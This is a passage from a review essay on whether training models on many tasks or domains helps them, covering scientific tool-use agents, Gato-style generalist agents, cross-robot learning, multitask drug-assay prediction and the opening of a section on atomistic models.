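Li, Moussa and colleagues concluded that most disciplines did not benefit from the others' data. Geographic information science was the exception, apparently because many of its problems need general programming tools that appear in the other disciplines' code. But judging by the percentages, each discipline had only 20 to 30 test problems. The loss in bioinformatics would then be two problems and the gain in geography three, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit or harm in any discipline.

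In *SciAgentGym*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that solve scientific problems by calling software tools, such as a program that calculates the shape of a molecule. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on different sets of examples and measured the percentage of 259 test tasks it solved.

| Fine-tuning examples | Physics | Chemistry | Life sciences | Materials | Overall |
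|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 28.6 | 24.1 | 7.1 | 23.4 |
| Generic tools | 21.1 | 21.0 | 20.1 | 3.7 | 18.5 |
| Physics tools | 30.5 | 31.5 | 25.0 | 17.1 | 28.2 |
| Chemistry tools | 24.8 | 35.6 | 31.2 | 20.0 | 28.2 |
| Merged scientific tools | 33.0 | 35.2 | 31.0 | 9.1 | 30.1 |

Examples from physics or chemistry improved results in every science. Examples with generic tools, such as web search and calendars, lowered results in every science, by 4.9 points overall. Shen and colleagues think scientific examples teach habits such as checking constraints and tracking numerical precision. But the scientific examples also came from the same software environment as the test, which could have helped regardless of their subject.

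Most of those gains are relative to a model with no fine-tuning, and mixing the sciences adds less. The merged model beats the physics specialist on physics by 2.5 points, or about three tasks, and is 0.4 points behind the chemistry specialist on chemistry. On materials it does much worse than the chemistry specialist, though the gap is only about four tasks. This is fairly good evidence that models can learn tool use from training on some science, but weak evidence that mixing sciences helps.

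Transfer is more uneven in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training favours the attempts that succeed. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 problems from each of four domains: maths, science, logic and puzzles. Training on any one domain raised the model's maths score by 18 to 26 points. Training on logic raised its logic score by 77 points, but training on any of the other three raised it by only 4 to 13.

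The gain in maths may come from ability the model already had, rather than from transfer of something newly learned. Yang and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already included a lot of maths, and that reinforcement learning of almost any kind brought out the resulting ability. Pretraining had probably included far fewer logic problems of the kind in the test, so there was less ability to bring out.

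Training order also made a large difference. A model trained on maths and then science scored 83% on maths and 41% on science, compared with 78% and 25% when the order was reversed. Mixing maths, science and logic from the start gave the results below.

| Test | Trained on that domain | Trained on all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Science | 38.3% | 40.0% |
| Logic | 88.1% | 95.4% |

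Science training lowered the logic score whether it came before or after logic training, but the model trained on the mixture scored higher on logic than the logic specialist. Harm from learning two subjects one after the other is therefore poor evidence that they conflict. The model may forget the first subject, and mixing can prevent that. The experiment used one small model, and the paper does not explain why order matters.

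In *CrossTrace*, Bouras (2026) reports the most favourable result for mixing fields. He fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to propose research hypotheses, using examples that lay out the reasoning in published papers. In both biomedicine and computer science, a model trained on equal parts of the two reached more than 99% of the score of a specialist trained on that field alone. It did so with less data from each field than the specialist had, because all the models were trained on the same total number of examples.

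The transfer may have been mostly in format. None of the model's answers had the required structure before fine-tuning, and all of them did after fine-tuning on the full dataset. Other language models graded the answers, and they might have scored well-organised hypotheses highly regardless of the quality of the science.

Bouras also cites MegaScience, a 2025 dataset of 1.25 million examples from seven disciplines, as showing that models trained on a mixture of sciences beat "single-domain instruct models" and that larger models benefit most. An instruct model is normally a general-purpose assistant, though, not a copy of the same model trained on one science. Beating such models is evidence that the dataset is good, but it doesn't isolate the effect of mixing disciplines.

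### Which findings have held up

The most durable finding is that the content of the other task matters more than the extra training itself. Training on something uninformative about the target brought no benefit or did harm, both with Caruana's shuffled laboratory results and, almost thirty years later, with the generic tools in SciAgentGym. Transfer has also remained uneven. A jointly trained model is seldom the best available at everything it learned, whether it is a small network predicting a robot's surroundings or a language model solving maths and logic problems.

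Rules for predicting transfer have been less successful. Training a network on tasks that people consider related may not help it, and a pairing that works with one network size or training order may fail with another. Gains can be large when data is scarce, but they aren't guaranteed.

Caruana suspected in 1997 that there might never be a theory of relatedness that could reliably predict which tasks would help each other. Developers still rely heavily on trial and error. *BandiK* (Millinghoffer, Formanek and colleagues, 2025) offers a faster way to find helpful partners for each of 22 drug-related tasks, but it still works by generating 398 candidate groups and training networks to see which do best.

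## Did Gato and later generalist agents beat specialists?

Gato, a generalist model that DeepMind released in 2022, mostly failed to beat agents trained on a narrower range of tasks. An agent is a model that chooses actions, such as pressing buttons in a game or moving a robot arm, and observes the results. Later robot models have beaten specialists more often, though not reliably, and usually with the help of data from other robots doing similar work.

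### How Gato turned everything into tokens

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, describe Gato as one network that can chat, caption images, play Atari video games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It works like a language model, predicting the next token in a sequence. To make this possible, they had to put very different kinds of data into a common form:

- They split text into pieces of words, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
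- They represented button presses and other discrete values as whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- They scaled continuous values, such as the turning force at a robot's joint, to between −1 and 1, then sorted them into 1,024 equal bins numbered from 32,000 to 33,023. A scaled force of 0.5 becomes token 32,768.
- They cut images into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, and a small network turned each square into a list of numbers that the main network could read.

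A recording of a game becomes a sequence of alternating images and actions. To play, Gato predicts the next action tokens, software converts them into a button press, and the game returns a new image. Only text and actions counted towards the training loss, so Gato was not trained to predict images or sensor readings.

Most of the recordings used to train Gato came from specialist agents, each trained by reinforcement learning in one environment. Reed and colleagues kept the attempts in which a specialist scored at least 80% of its best sustained level, and trained Gato to imitate them. About 85% of the training mixture was control data like this, and the rest was text and images. The researchers limited Gato to 1.2 billion parameters so that it could control a robot in real time.

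Gato learned 604 tasks and scored above 50% on more than 450 of them, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the score of the specialist that supplied the training recordings. It averaged 93% on BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds with written instructions, but only 31% on the main set of Atari games. One network can evidently learn hundreds of tasks, but these scores don't show whether training on some tasks improved performance on others.

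### Gato against narrower agents

To measure how much training on many domains hurt Gato's Atari performance, Reed and colleagues trained an agent of the same size on 51 Atari games alone. It beat the average human on 44 games, compared with 23 for Gato. In the other seven, the specialist agents whose recorded play it learned from were also below human level.

Gato probably had enough training on Atari. The games made up 9.5% of its training mixture, so it went through the Atari recordings about 40 times. Limited model capacity is a more plausible explanation for the gap, and Reed and colleagues suggested that a larger Gato might do better. The Atari-only agent was also a generalist of a kind, since it learned 51 games at once. The result therefore counts against adding domains beyond Atari rather than against joint training in general.

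They also trained an agent with 79 million parameters, a fifteenth of Gato's size, on 50 simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. It succeeded in 96.6% of attempts. Gato averaged 87% of the expert score on Meta-World, but that is a different measure, and Gato received extra information from the simulator.

On a real robot, the result was closer to a tie. The task was to stack a red block on a blue one, using shapes that weren't in the training data. Gato succeeded in 50.2% of attempts and an earlier single-task model in 49%. Gato made 1,000 attempts, so chance could easily account for a gap of 1.2 points. The gap varied by shape, with Gato 11 points ahead on one set and 6 points behind on another. The two models had different designs, so this wasn't a matched comparison.

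### Four tasks that Gato had not seen

An ablation gives better evidence about transfer. Reed and colleagues removed four tasks from the training data and pretrained several versions of a 364-million-parameter Gato. One version was trained on all the remaining data, another only on data from the same domain as the held-out task, and another only on text and images. They then fine-tuned each version, and a model with no pretraining, on up to 1,000 demonstrations of the held-out task.

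| Held-out task | Best starting point | Text and images alone, compared with no pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: swing up a pole and balance it | All data | No benefit |
| Assembly: put parts together with a simulated arm | All data, slightly ahead of same domain | Worse |
| DM Lab: collect apples in the right order in a 3D world | Same domain, with no gain from adding the rest | Better |
| Atari boxing | No pretraining | Worse |

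Cartpole and assembly are the clearest cases of positive transfer from outside a task's own domain. The helpful data probably came from other control tasks, because text and images alone had no effect on cartpole and harmed assembly. Unlike those two tasks, DM Lab involves processing images, and its scenes look fairly natural, which may be why captioned photographs gave the model a useful start. But DM Lab's own data already brought the score close to the maximum, so other domains could add little.

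Reed and colleagues suspect that pretraining didn't help with the Atari game Boxing because the game looks so different from the other data. Pretraining on other Atari games didn't help either. They cite earlier work that found transfer between Atari games difficult, because the games differ in controls and strategy as well as appearance.

In the same kind of ablation on simulated block stacking, the version of Gato pretrained only on stacking did best overall. A version pretrained only on a set of simulated control tasks also beat the full Gato, both before any fine-tuning and after a lot of it. Reed and colleagues took these results as a sign that Gato may not use what it learned from text when it adapts to robotics.

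Pretraining made a much bigger difference when the goal changed to stacking the blue block on the green one. The full-size Gato, fine-tuned on 500 demonstrations that took under three hours to record on the real robot, succeeded 60% of the time. A model trained from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%. It usually moved towards the blue block and sometimes put it on the green one, but almost never left a stable stack.

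Gato had already trained on block stacking, so this gap isn't evidence that its games and conversations helped. Its pretraining data included about 387,000 successful stacks in simulation and 15,000 on the real robot, all of red on blue. Gato could already grip and place blocks with this arm, and mainly had to learn which ones to use. Measuring the contribution of distant domains would require comparing Gato with a copy pretrained only on stacking, and in the simulated ablation such a copy did better. Reed and colleagues also added some simulated demonstrations of the new task to Gato's fine-tuning data, and it isn't clear that the model trained from scratch received them.

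### An open version with the same gap in the evidence

*Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues, 2024) introduced JAT, a model similar to Gato but about a sixth of its size, with publicly released code and data. JAT beat the average human on 21 Atari games. Its average expert-normalised score was close to Gato's on Atari (31.1% against 30.9%) but much lower on Meta-World (62.8% against 87.0%). Gallouédec and colleagues advise great caution in comparing these scores because the two projects used different experts to set the 100% mark.

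JAT learned BabyAI quickly, reaching 90% of the expert score after 30,000 of its 250,000 training steps. Gallouédec and colleagues think the similarity of the BabyAI tasks produced strong positive transfer, but they say they have no proof, which would require comparing JAT with models trained on single BabyAI tasks. They also knew of no work showing that generalist agents carry behaviour from one domain to another.

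JAT did benefit from a different kind of extra task, predicting its next observation, which Gato was not trained to do. In a test on six control tasks, giving this prediction a very small weight in the loss raised the average score from 94.5% to 99.1% of the expert's, while giving it equal weight with the actions appeared to slow learning. This resembles the benefit that Caruana got from predicting laboratory results.

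### Learning from other robots

Robotics offers a more practical test of transfer, because demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect. Laboratories also use robots with different arms, cameras and controls, so one laboratory's data may be of limited use to others. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) pooled 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot and trained models on data from nine of those kinds. Each model takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs seven numbers that control the position, angle and grip of the robot's hand.

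The first experiments used a 35-million-parameter design called RT-1. On five small datasets, the version trained on all the robots had an average success rate 50% higher than the same design trained on each dataset alone. On four of the five, it also beat the method developed by the dataset's creators. On a large dataset from Google's robot, however, joint training lowered success from 92% to 73%. A 55-billion-parameter model, RT-2-X, reached 91% with the same mixture of robot data. The smaller model may have lacked capacity, but RT-2-X had also learned from images and text on the web, so size wasn't the only difference.

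O'Neill and colleagues isolated the effect of other robots' data more cleanly by comparing 55-billion-parameter models that differed only in their robot data. They tested the models on Google's robot, using skills that appear in Bridge, a dataset from a different robot arm, but not in the Google robot's own data.

| Robot data used in training | Skills from the Bridge dataset | New objects and surroundings |
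|---|---|---|
| Google's robot only | 27.3% | 62% |
| All nine robots | 75.8% | 61% |
| All except Bridge | 42.8% | 54% |

Adding the other robots' data nearly tripled success on the Bridge skills, and removing the Bridge data eliminated about two-thirds of that gain. One robot can therefore learn a skill from recordings of another. The extra data did not improve performance on familiar skills with new objects and surroundings, which the model could already handle fairly well, probably because of its training on web data.

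A 5-billion-parameter model that started from weights pretrained on web images and text succeeded on 48.7% of the Bridge skills, while the same model trained from scratch on robot data scored 0%. This result supports open-ended breadth much more strongly than anything in Gato's ablations. But the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of web pretraining, because 5 billion parameters is a lot to train on robot data alone, and a smaller model trained from scratch might have done better.

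### What newer robot experiments found

Results since then have been mixed. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) notes that adding other robots' data often does not improve performance significantly over training on the target robot alone. It suggests that the available data is not enough to overcome the differences between robots' images and action formats.

*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that pretraining on one robot worked better than pretraining on many. A model pretrained on the multi-robot Open X-Embodiment data adapted faster to a new robot at first, but a model pretrained on Agibot World, which uses a single robot, overtook it. A good narrow dataset can therefore beat a broad one, even for transfer to a new robot. The result isn't evidence that mixing robots is harmful, because the two datasets also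 differ in quality.

The Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, compared training on one robot with training on three, and found that other robots' data generally helped. They also tested each robot on tasks that only another robot had demonstrated. The single-robot models had never seen these tasks and unsurprisingly did badly. The benefit was greatest for a humanoid with little data of its own, and small for ALOHA, a two-armed robot with a lot, which fits the common claim that tasks with scarce data gain the most. A training recipe that aligns the movements of different robots increased the benefit for ALOHA but did less for the humanoid, perhaps because its body is so different.

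The most informative recent experiment is in *EgoX* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Niu and colleagues trained two versions of the same model design, with and without pretraining on demonstrations by humans, physical robots and simulated robots. They then trained both versions on the same demonstrations of the target task and scored progress from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

| Test conditions | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
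|---|---|---|
| All | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Unfamiliar objects or surroundings | 0.53 | 0.77 |

The average covers 13 combinations of task and robot. Under unfamiliar conditions, most combinations had only seven attempts, but all 13 improved, which is very unlikely to have happened by chance. The pretrained model also beat, on average, a specialist method called ACT. However, the pretraining data could include other robots doing the same task, perhaps in conditions like those of the test. The experiment therefore supports sharing data between robots that do similar jobs, but gives little evidence about whether training on Atari or chemistry data would help them.

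Niu and colleagues also added the pretraining data in stages for six combinations. Human demonstrations alone improved performance under unfamiliar conditions in five of them. Adding data from other robots improved performance under familiar conditions in five. Then adding the target robot's recordings of other tasks improved performance under unfamiliar conditions in all six. Some of the gain therefore came from additional data from the target robot, which a specialist model for that robot could also have used.

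Whether pretraining helped depended on the model's design. Niu and colleagues normally gave each type of sensor and movement its own small module, connected to a shared network. When they merged these modules, pretraining made performance worse on three of four tasks, and progress on one kitchen task fell to zero. That task begins with walking, which depends on only three of the 51 numbers in the robot's action. Niu and colleagues suggest that a dedicated module may protect this small but essential part of the output.

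Other recent work supports the view that the choice of data matters more than its variety. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) found that adding demonstrations of different robots doing matching tasks in similar scenes improved transfer much more than adding more diverse data. *EWAM* (2026) found that pretraining on human recordings also helped, raising a robot's best success rate on 50 simulated tasks from 40.1% to 66.9%.

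### How capable robot generalists are now

Google DeepMind's robot models start from Gemini, the company's general-purpose model, so they are open-ended generalists. In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a version fine-tuned for a new two-armed robot roughly matched or slightly outperformed a leading single-task method on familiar tasks. It did much better than that method when the researchers changed the objects, starting positions or appearance of the scene. The two systems differed in design and training, so the advantage can't be credited to breadth alone.

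On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the latest version, which Google DeepMind calls its most capable robot model. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying bows and transferring liquids with a pipette, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline's, depending on the type of task. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid using this model and a separate planning model picked and sorted car parts with 96% success, though Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts.

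These results compare a new system with an older one, not with a matched specialist. They also leave out much of the work of moving a model to a new robot. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) points out that two systems with the same success rate can need very different amounts of adjustment beforehand. For example, a hand with a different number of fingers may need a different grip to lift the same cup. The amount of work may be shrinking. Google DeepMind's page *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, about a smaller model that runs on the robot itself, reports that adapting it to a completely new robot takes fewer than 200 examples.

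## Does training on hundreds of assays improve drug-activity prediction?

A network trained on many drug assays usually predicts the results of each one better than the same network trained on that assay alone. The improvement is smaller and less consistent in tests that resemble real drug discovery, and simpler single-assay models sometimes match the multi-assay network.

An assay is a laboratory test of what a molecule does, such as whether it blocks a certain protein or damages cells. When a drug company screens a large collection of molecules, often only 1–2% are active, so a model that ranks the molecules most likely to be active first can save a lot of laboratory work.

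Many of these models take as input a molecular fingerprint, a list of perhaps 1,024 zeros and ones. Software breaks the molecule into small overlapping fragments, each centred on one atom, and assigns every fragment a position in the list. A one means the molecule contains a fragment assigned to that position. A multitask network passes the fingerprint through layers shared by all assays, then through a separate output for each assay. Most molecules have results from only a few assays, so for each molecule, training ignores the outputs without a measurement.

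Researchers often score the predictions by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen active molecule above a randomly chosen inactive one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### From 15 datasets to 259

Multitask networks attracted attention in drug discovery after Merck's 2012 contest to predict the activity of molecules in 15 of its datasets. The winning entry combined several methods, including multitask networks. *Using Deep Learning to Predict Molecule Activity with Its Structure* (Ma, 2018), by a Merck researcher, reports that the entry's predictions had an average correlation of 0.70 with the measured activities. The correlation was 0.65 for Merck's usual method, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

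Sceptics objected that 15 datasets were too few to rule out luck and that the gain was too small to justify the added complexity. The winning entry also differed from Merck's method in several ways, so its success is weak evidence that training on the assays together improved its predictions.

Ramsundar, Kearnes and colleagues (2015) tested that directly, and on a much larger scale, in *Massively Multitask Networks for Drug Discovery*. They trained one network on 259 public datasets, which held 37.8 million measurements of 1.6 million compounds. The layers shared across datasets were a wide one of 2,000 units followed by a narrow one of 100. The narrow layer limits how many weights belong to each assay alone. This matters because some datasets contain only 30 active molecules, which a network can easily memorise.

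The table gives the median AUC for three groups of datasets. PCBA comes from the public PubChem database, MUV was designed to avoid common pitfalls in this kind of test, and Tox21 covers toxicity.

| Model | PCBA (128 datasets) | MUV (17) | Tox21 (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network design, one assay each | 0.809 | 0.745 | 0.740 |
| Best of four single-assay models | 0.824 | 0.781 | 0.790 |
| Joint network | 0.873 | 0.841 | 0.818 |

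On PCBA, training the same design jointly reduces the share of active–inactive pairs in the wrong order from 19% to 13%. The second row uses a tougher baseline, the best score on each dataset among logistic regression (a simple weighted sum of the inputs), a random forest and two kinds of single-assay network. Against this baseline, the gain on Tox21 shrinks from 0.078 to 0.028, because random forests alone scored 0.790. The baseline is slightly too strong, since it picks each winner after the results are known, but the joint network still beat it on roughly four datasets in five.

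The comparison leaves out a fourth group of 102 datasets, on which every model in the table had a median AUC of at least 0.99. Removing that group from the training data made predictions for the other groups worse. The joint network also had the advantage of more training, though the difference is much smaller per dataset than in total. It trained for 50 million steps, or about 190,000 for each of its 259 datasets, while each single-assay version trained for 100,000.

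Ramsundar and colleagues tested how the benefit depends on the number of assays by training networks on ten chosen assays plus a growing random selection of others, up to 249 in all. Predictions for several of the ten got worse at first. With all 249, predictions for nine of the ten were better than with single-assay training, and average performance was still rising, though more slowly.

Adding assays usually adds data as well, so another experiment varied the two separately. Predictions for the original ten assays improved when the same amount of added data was spread over more assays, and also when more data was added without changing the number of assays. If the aim is to improve predictions for other assays, a developer with a fixed budget for measurements might therefore do better with many small assays than a few large ones.

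The network's shared features were much less useful for assays outside the training set. For each of ten such assays, Ramsundar and colleagues started a single-assay network from the joint network's weights and fine-tuned it. Even with weights from training on 249 datasets, the average gain was only about 0.01 AUC, and some assays never benefited. With weights from training on ten datasets, results for many assays were worse than with random starting weights. If joint training had mainly taught the network general chemistry, more of the benefit should have carried over to new assays.

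### Do shared molecules explain the gain?

Ramsundar and colleagues suspected that two assays help each other when they share active molecules. For each active molecule in a dataset, they counted the other datasets in which it was also active, then averaged these counts across the dataset. Datasets with higher averages tended to gain more from joint training. A straight-line fit to these averages accounts for about a third of the variation in gains (r² = 0.33).

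That figure depends on measuring the gains in log-odds, the logarithm of AUC / (1 − AUC). On this scale, an improvement from 0.98 to 0.99 counts as much as one from 0.50 to 0.67. Measuring the gains in plain AUC gives an r² of only 0.09, so shared active molecules partly explain the gains at best. The type of protein an assay targets didn't help explain them, because nearly every type benefited and none benefited clearly more than the rest.

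Shared molecules can also bias the test in favor of joint training. Ramsundar and colleagues used random cross-validation, splitting each dataset at random into five parts and testing on each part a network trained on the other four. Chemists tend to make molecules in series, so a random split leaves close relatives of many test molecules in the training data. This inflates any model's score, but it can inflate a joint model's score more, because a molecule in the test set for one assay may be in the training set for a similar assay. The joint network can then learn from that other result, which a single-assay network never sees.

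Ramsundar and colleagues checked for this kind of leakage by comparing assays that shared a target protein with another assay to assays with a unique target. The assays with shared targets gained slightly more, but the joint network beat single-assay networks about equally often in both groups, so the team concluded that leakage was not significant. This check could miss leakage between assays that have different targets but test the same molecules. The MUV datasets, which gained the most, overlap substantially with PCBA.

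### Tests with newer or unfamiliar molecules

Two of the same researchers soon ran a more realistic test with data from Vertex Pharmaceuticals. *Modeling Industrial ADMET Data with Multitask Networks* (Kearnes, Goldman and Pande, 2016) used about 280,000 results from 22 datasets on properties such as solubility and metabolism. The researchers trained their models on older results and tested them on roughly the most recent fifth of each dataset.

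They tried five network designs, each with two ways of weighting the assays. In the date-based test, the median AUC difference favored joint training in all ten comparisons, by between 0.004 and 0.033, but joint training won on significantly more datasets than it lost in only two of them. With random cross-validation, it won consistently with every design. The benefit was less dependable in the date-based test but not necessarily absent, because a sample of 22 datasets can easily miss a small effect.

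Kearnes and colleagues also added more than 500 other assays, for a total of about 38 million measurements. On average, this either made no significant difference or made predictions worse, whereas the curve in the 2015 experiment had kept rising. Some individual datasets did benefit. Three of these were large datasets with related targets, and the added data contained more assays of the same kind, so the relevance of the added data seems to have mattered more than the amount.

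Splitting by date can still leak information if each dataset has its own cut-off, because the training data for one assay may be newer than the test data for another. But when Kearnes and colleagues applied a single cut-off to all the data, the results didn't change significantly.

Walter, Allen and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the benefits of imputation models over traditional QSAR models*, tested the effect of shared molecules more directly, using two collections of 12 toxicity assays each. When they kept the test molecules out of the training data for every assay, joint training helped little. When they held out only some of a molecule's results and let the models use the rest, predictions clearly improved. The improvement was greatest for molecules with results from many other assays and for molecules unlike those in the training data.

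But joint training can also help with molecules that are new to every assay. In *Large-Scale Modeling of Sparse Protein Kinase Activity Data*, Luukkonen, Meijer and colleagues (2023) collected measurements of 82,982 molecules against 198 kinases, a family of related proteins that many cancer drugs target. The measurements covered only 1.3% of the possible molecule-kinase pairs. They split the data by molecule, so no test molecule appeared in the training data for any kinase. The table gives the median R² across kinases, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

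| Model | Random split | Test molecules unlike the training ones |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, one kinase each | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Same network design, all kinases | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Random forest, one kinase each | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Boosted trees, one kinase each | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Boosted trees, all kinases | 0.61 | 0.23 |

Joint training improved the neural network by 0.10 on both splits. Part of that gain may come from tuning, because Luukkonen and colleagues chose the settings for the joint network and then reused them for the single-kinase ones. Even with the gain, the network only matched random forests each trained on one kinase. Boosted trees, which add decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors, gained less from joint training but gave the best results overall. All the models did badly on unfamiliar molecules, so whether training was joint or separate mattered much less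 there than how different the new molecules were.

### When one assay's results help another

Merck's researchers found one way the benefit can arise. Ma describes experiments with Yuting Xu and other colleagues on OX2, one of the 15 contest datasets, which measures activity against a brain receptor. They trained networks on OX2 paired with each of the other datasets in turn, then looked closely at the pairing with OX1, which covers a related receptor. The two datasets shared 2,327 molecules, whose activities in the two datasets had a correlation of 0.65.

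The team then replaced the OX1 activities with invented values, some unrelated to the OX2 activities and others negatively correlated with them. They concluded that a multitask network draws on molecules with similar structures in the other dataset. This makes predictions better or worse depending on whether the two kinds of activity are correlated.

Shared molecules are a legitimate advantage when a company already has results for them. If it has tested a molecule on OX1, it can reasonably use the result to predict activity on OX2, and Ma recommends choosing extra datasets with this in mind. If chemists have designed a molecule but not yet made it, there are no other results to use, so a test that lets the model use such results will overestimate how much joint training helps.

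### Pooling data across drug companies

Drug companies hold far more assay data than the public databases do, but they don't want competitors to see it. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* describes how ten of them used federated learning to train a shared model in the MELLODDY project. Each company calculated updates to the model from its own data, which never left the company, and a central platform combined the updates.

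*MELLODDY* (2022) describes a project covering more than 2.6 billion measurements, about 70 times as many as the 2015 experiment, across 21 million molecules and 40,000 assays. All ten companies got better predictions overall than from models trained only on their own data. Adding data continued to help, with diminishing returns. The gains were markedly larger for safety tests and pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs, distributes and removes a drug).

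The gains were modest for such a large increase in data. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, the shared model closed about 4% of the gap to a perfect score when classifying molecules and about 2% when predicting numerical values. A company with a classification score of 0.70 would therefore reach about 0.71. A measure of how many molecules the models could handle with confidence rose more, by a median of 12%.

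Confidentiality also makes such a project hard to test. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that companies can't even reveal which of their molecules resemble a competitor's. That makes it difficult to keep molecules similar to the test molecules out of the training data.

Drug companies are still interested in the approach. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (2026) describes a platform on which Eli Lilly lets other companies use its models in return for training on their data. It also describes a five-company pilot for antibodies and other biological drugs.

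### What newer molecular models gain

Recent models usually represent a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds instead of a fingerprint. Many are first pretrained on millions of molecules without assay results, which raises the question of whether joint training on many assays still improves their predictions.

Adrian, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Multitask finetuning and acceleration of chemical pretrained models for small molecule drug property prediction*, using Merck's data on 30 properties of about 800,000 compounds. They trained models on older compounds and tested them on the newest fifth. Two of the models, KERMT and KPGT, were already pretrained, while Chemprop started from scratch. The table gives the squared correlation between predictions and measurements for five of the properties, first with a separate model for each property and then with joint training on all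 30.

| Property | Chemprop | KPGT | KERMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage through a cell layer | 0.591 → 0.657 | 0.596 → 0.622 | 0.641 → 0.712 |
| Exposed polar surface | 0.816 → 0.805 | 0.819 → 0.817 | 0.813 → 0.822 |
| Fraction unbound in human plasma | 0.625 → 0.641 | 0.598 → 0.550 | 0.594 → 0.666 |
| Removal by a rat transport protein | 0.578 → 0.582 | 0.575 → 0.589 | 0.605 → 0.683 |
| Time spent in a rat's body | 0.023 → 0.085 | 0.072 → 0.128 | 0.052 → 0.096 |

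Joint training improved KERMT on all five properties, and the jointly trained model was the best or tied for the best on nearly every one. KPGT benefited little, and on public data joint training made it worse on more than half of the assays. Whether the same set of assays produces positive transfer can therefore depend on the model. Adrian and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from pretraining. KERMT learns to predict the chemical surroundings of each atom, which may prepare it better to learn many properties at once, but they haven't tested this with an ablation.

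KERMT improved slightly as the number of properties increased, while Chemprop stayed about the same or got marginally worse. Larger sets were more likely to include a property closely correlated with the target, so KERMT's improvement may come from that one property as well as from having more data.

Some researchers have since taken joint training as their starting point, and how to limit its harm remains an open question. In *Probabilistic Contrastive Pretraining for Multi-task ADME Property Prediction*, Xue, Veccham and colleagues (2026) gave each assay its own small output network, partly to reduce negative transfer. Their pretraining method improved on KERMT by 8–10% on average across three collections of 4, 9 and 25 assays. Both models trained jointly on the assays, so the gain shows the value of better pretraining rather than of more assays. *AIM* (2025) instead learns how to adjust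 conflicting gradients during training.

The two KERMT projects got different results when pretraining included molecules like those in the assays. Xue and colleagues found that adding such molecules to 11 million public ones improved predictions. Adrian and colleagues found no significant benefit from pretraining on Merck's own 800,000 molecules. The difference could be due to the smaller size of Merck's collection or to the change in pretraining method.

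Smaller studies show the same unevenness from one assay to the next:

- *Improved estimation of intrinsic solubility of drug-like molecules through multi-task graph transformer* (2025) reports that joint training beat the same design trained on solubility alone.
- *Carcinogenicity prediction via multi-task learning of cross-organ representations with attention mechanisms* (2026) reports that a joint model did better than single-organ models for cancers of the liver, lung and stomach, but not of the breast.
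- Valsecchi, Collarile and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting molecular activity on nuclear receptors by multi-task neural networks*, compared methods on 30 tasks and found none that was systematically better.

One model can now cover a very wide range of assays without performing much worse than other systems. In *CheMLT-F*, Mun and Fazli (2026) trained a single compact model to predict more than 680 properties and activities. It matched the best published toxicity models, set new records on physical and chemical properties, and was competitive at predicting how strongly drugs bind to proteins. Because these comparisons are with other teams' systems, they don't show that training on many assays caused the good results.

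### Choosing which assays to combine

If choosing the right assays to train together matters more than the number of assays, developers need a way to find good combinations. The BandiK experiments cover 22 protein targets, and each could be trained with any of about 2.1 million sets of the others, counting the option of none. BandiK narrows these down by first measuring how pairs of assays affect each other.

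Millinghoffer and colleagues trained a network on every pair of targets, using 500 random splits of 31,006 compounds. They split the data by scaffold, the core structure that related molecules share, to make the test harder. They also trained on all 22 targets together and on every set of 21, to see which targets did harm when trained with the rest. From these results they mapped which targets helped or harmed others, and used the maps to propose sets of helper targets. The method then used most of its remaining training runs on the sets that were hardest to tell apart.

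Training with a few of the targets improved predictions for many others, while two targets seemed unrelated to all the rest. The best set of targets to train together varied from target to target. For 18 of the 22 targets, the best set was one the method had built for a different target, so looking only at a target's own best partners would often have missed it. Predictions for every target were better with its best set than alone, but the same test scores were used to choose the sets and to measure the improvement, which may exaggerate it.

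Millinghoffer and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to shared features rather than shared data. If they are right, the benefit may extend to new molecules, which have no results in other assays. Their evidence is indirect, though, because they drew this conclusion from which kinds of helper set worked best and did not vary how many molecules the assays had in common.

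## Can one model of atoms match specialists in molecules, materials and catalysts?

A single model can come close to the best specialists in all three fields and beat them on some tests, if it is large enough. In the most direct comparison so far, training on every field at once made small models worse but large ones better in most cases.

These models learn from physics calculations, not laboratory assays. The equations of quantum mechanics describe how any group of atoms behaves, but solving them exactly takes far too long for all but the smallest groups. The usual shortcut is density functional theory (DFT), which works with the density of electrons at each point in space instead of following every electron. A DFT program takes the positions of the atoms and calculates the energy of the whole group and the force on each atom. Researchers use these results to predict, for example, whether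 a crystal is stable or how strongly a gas sticks to a catalyst.

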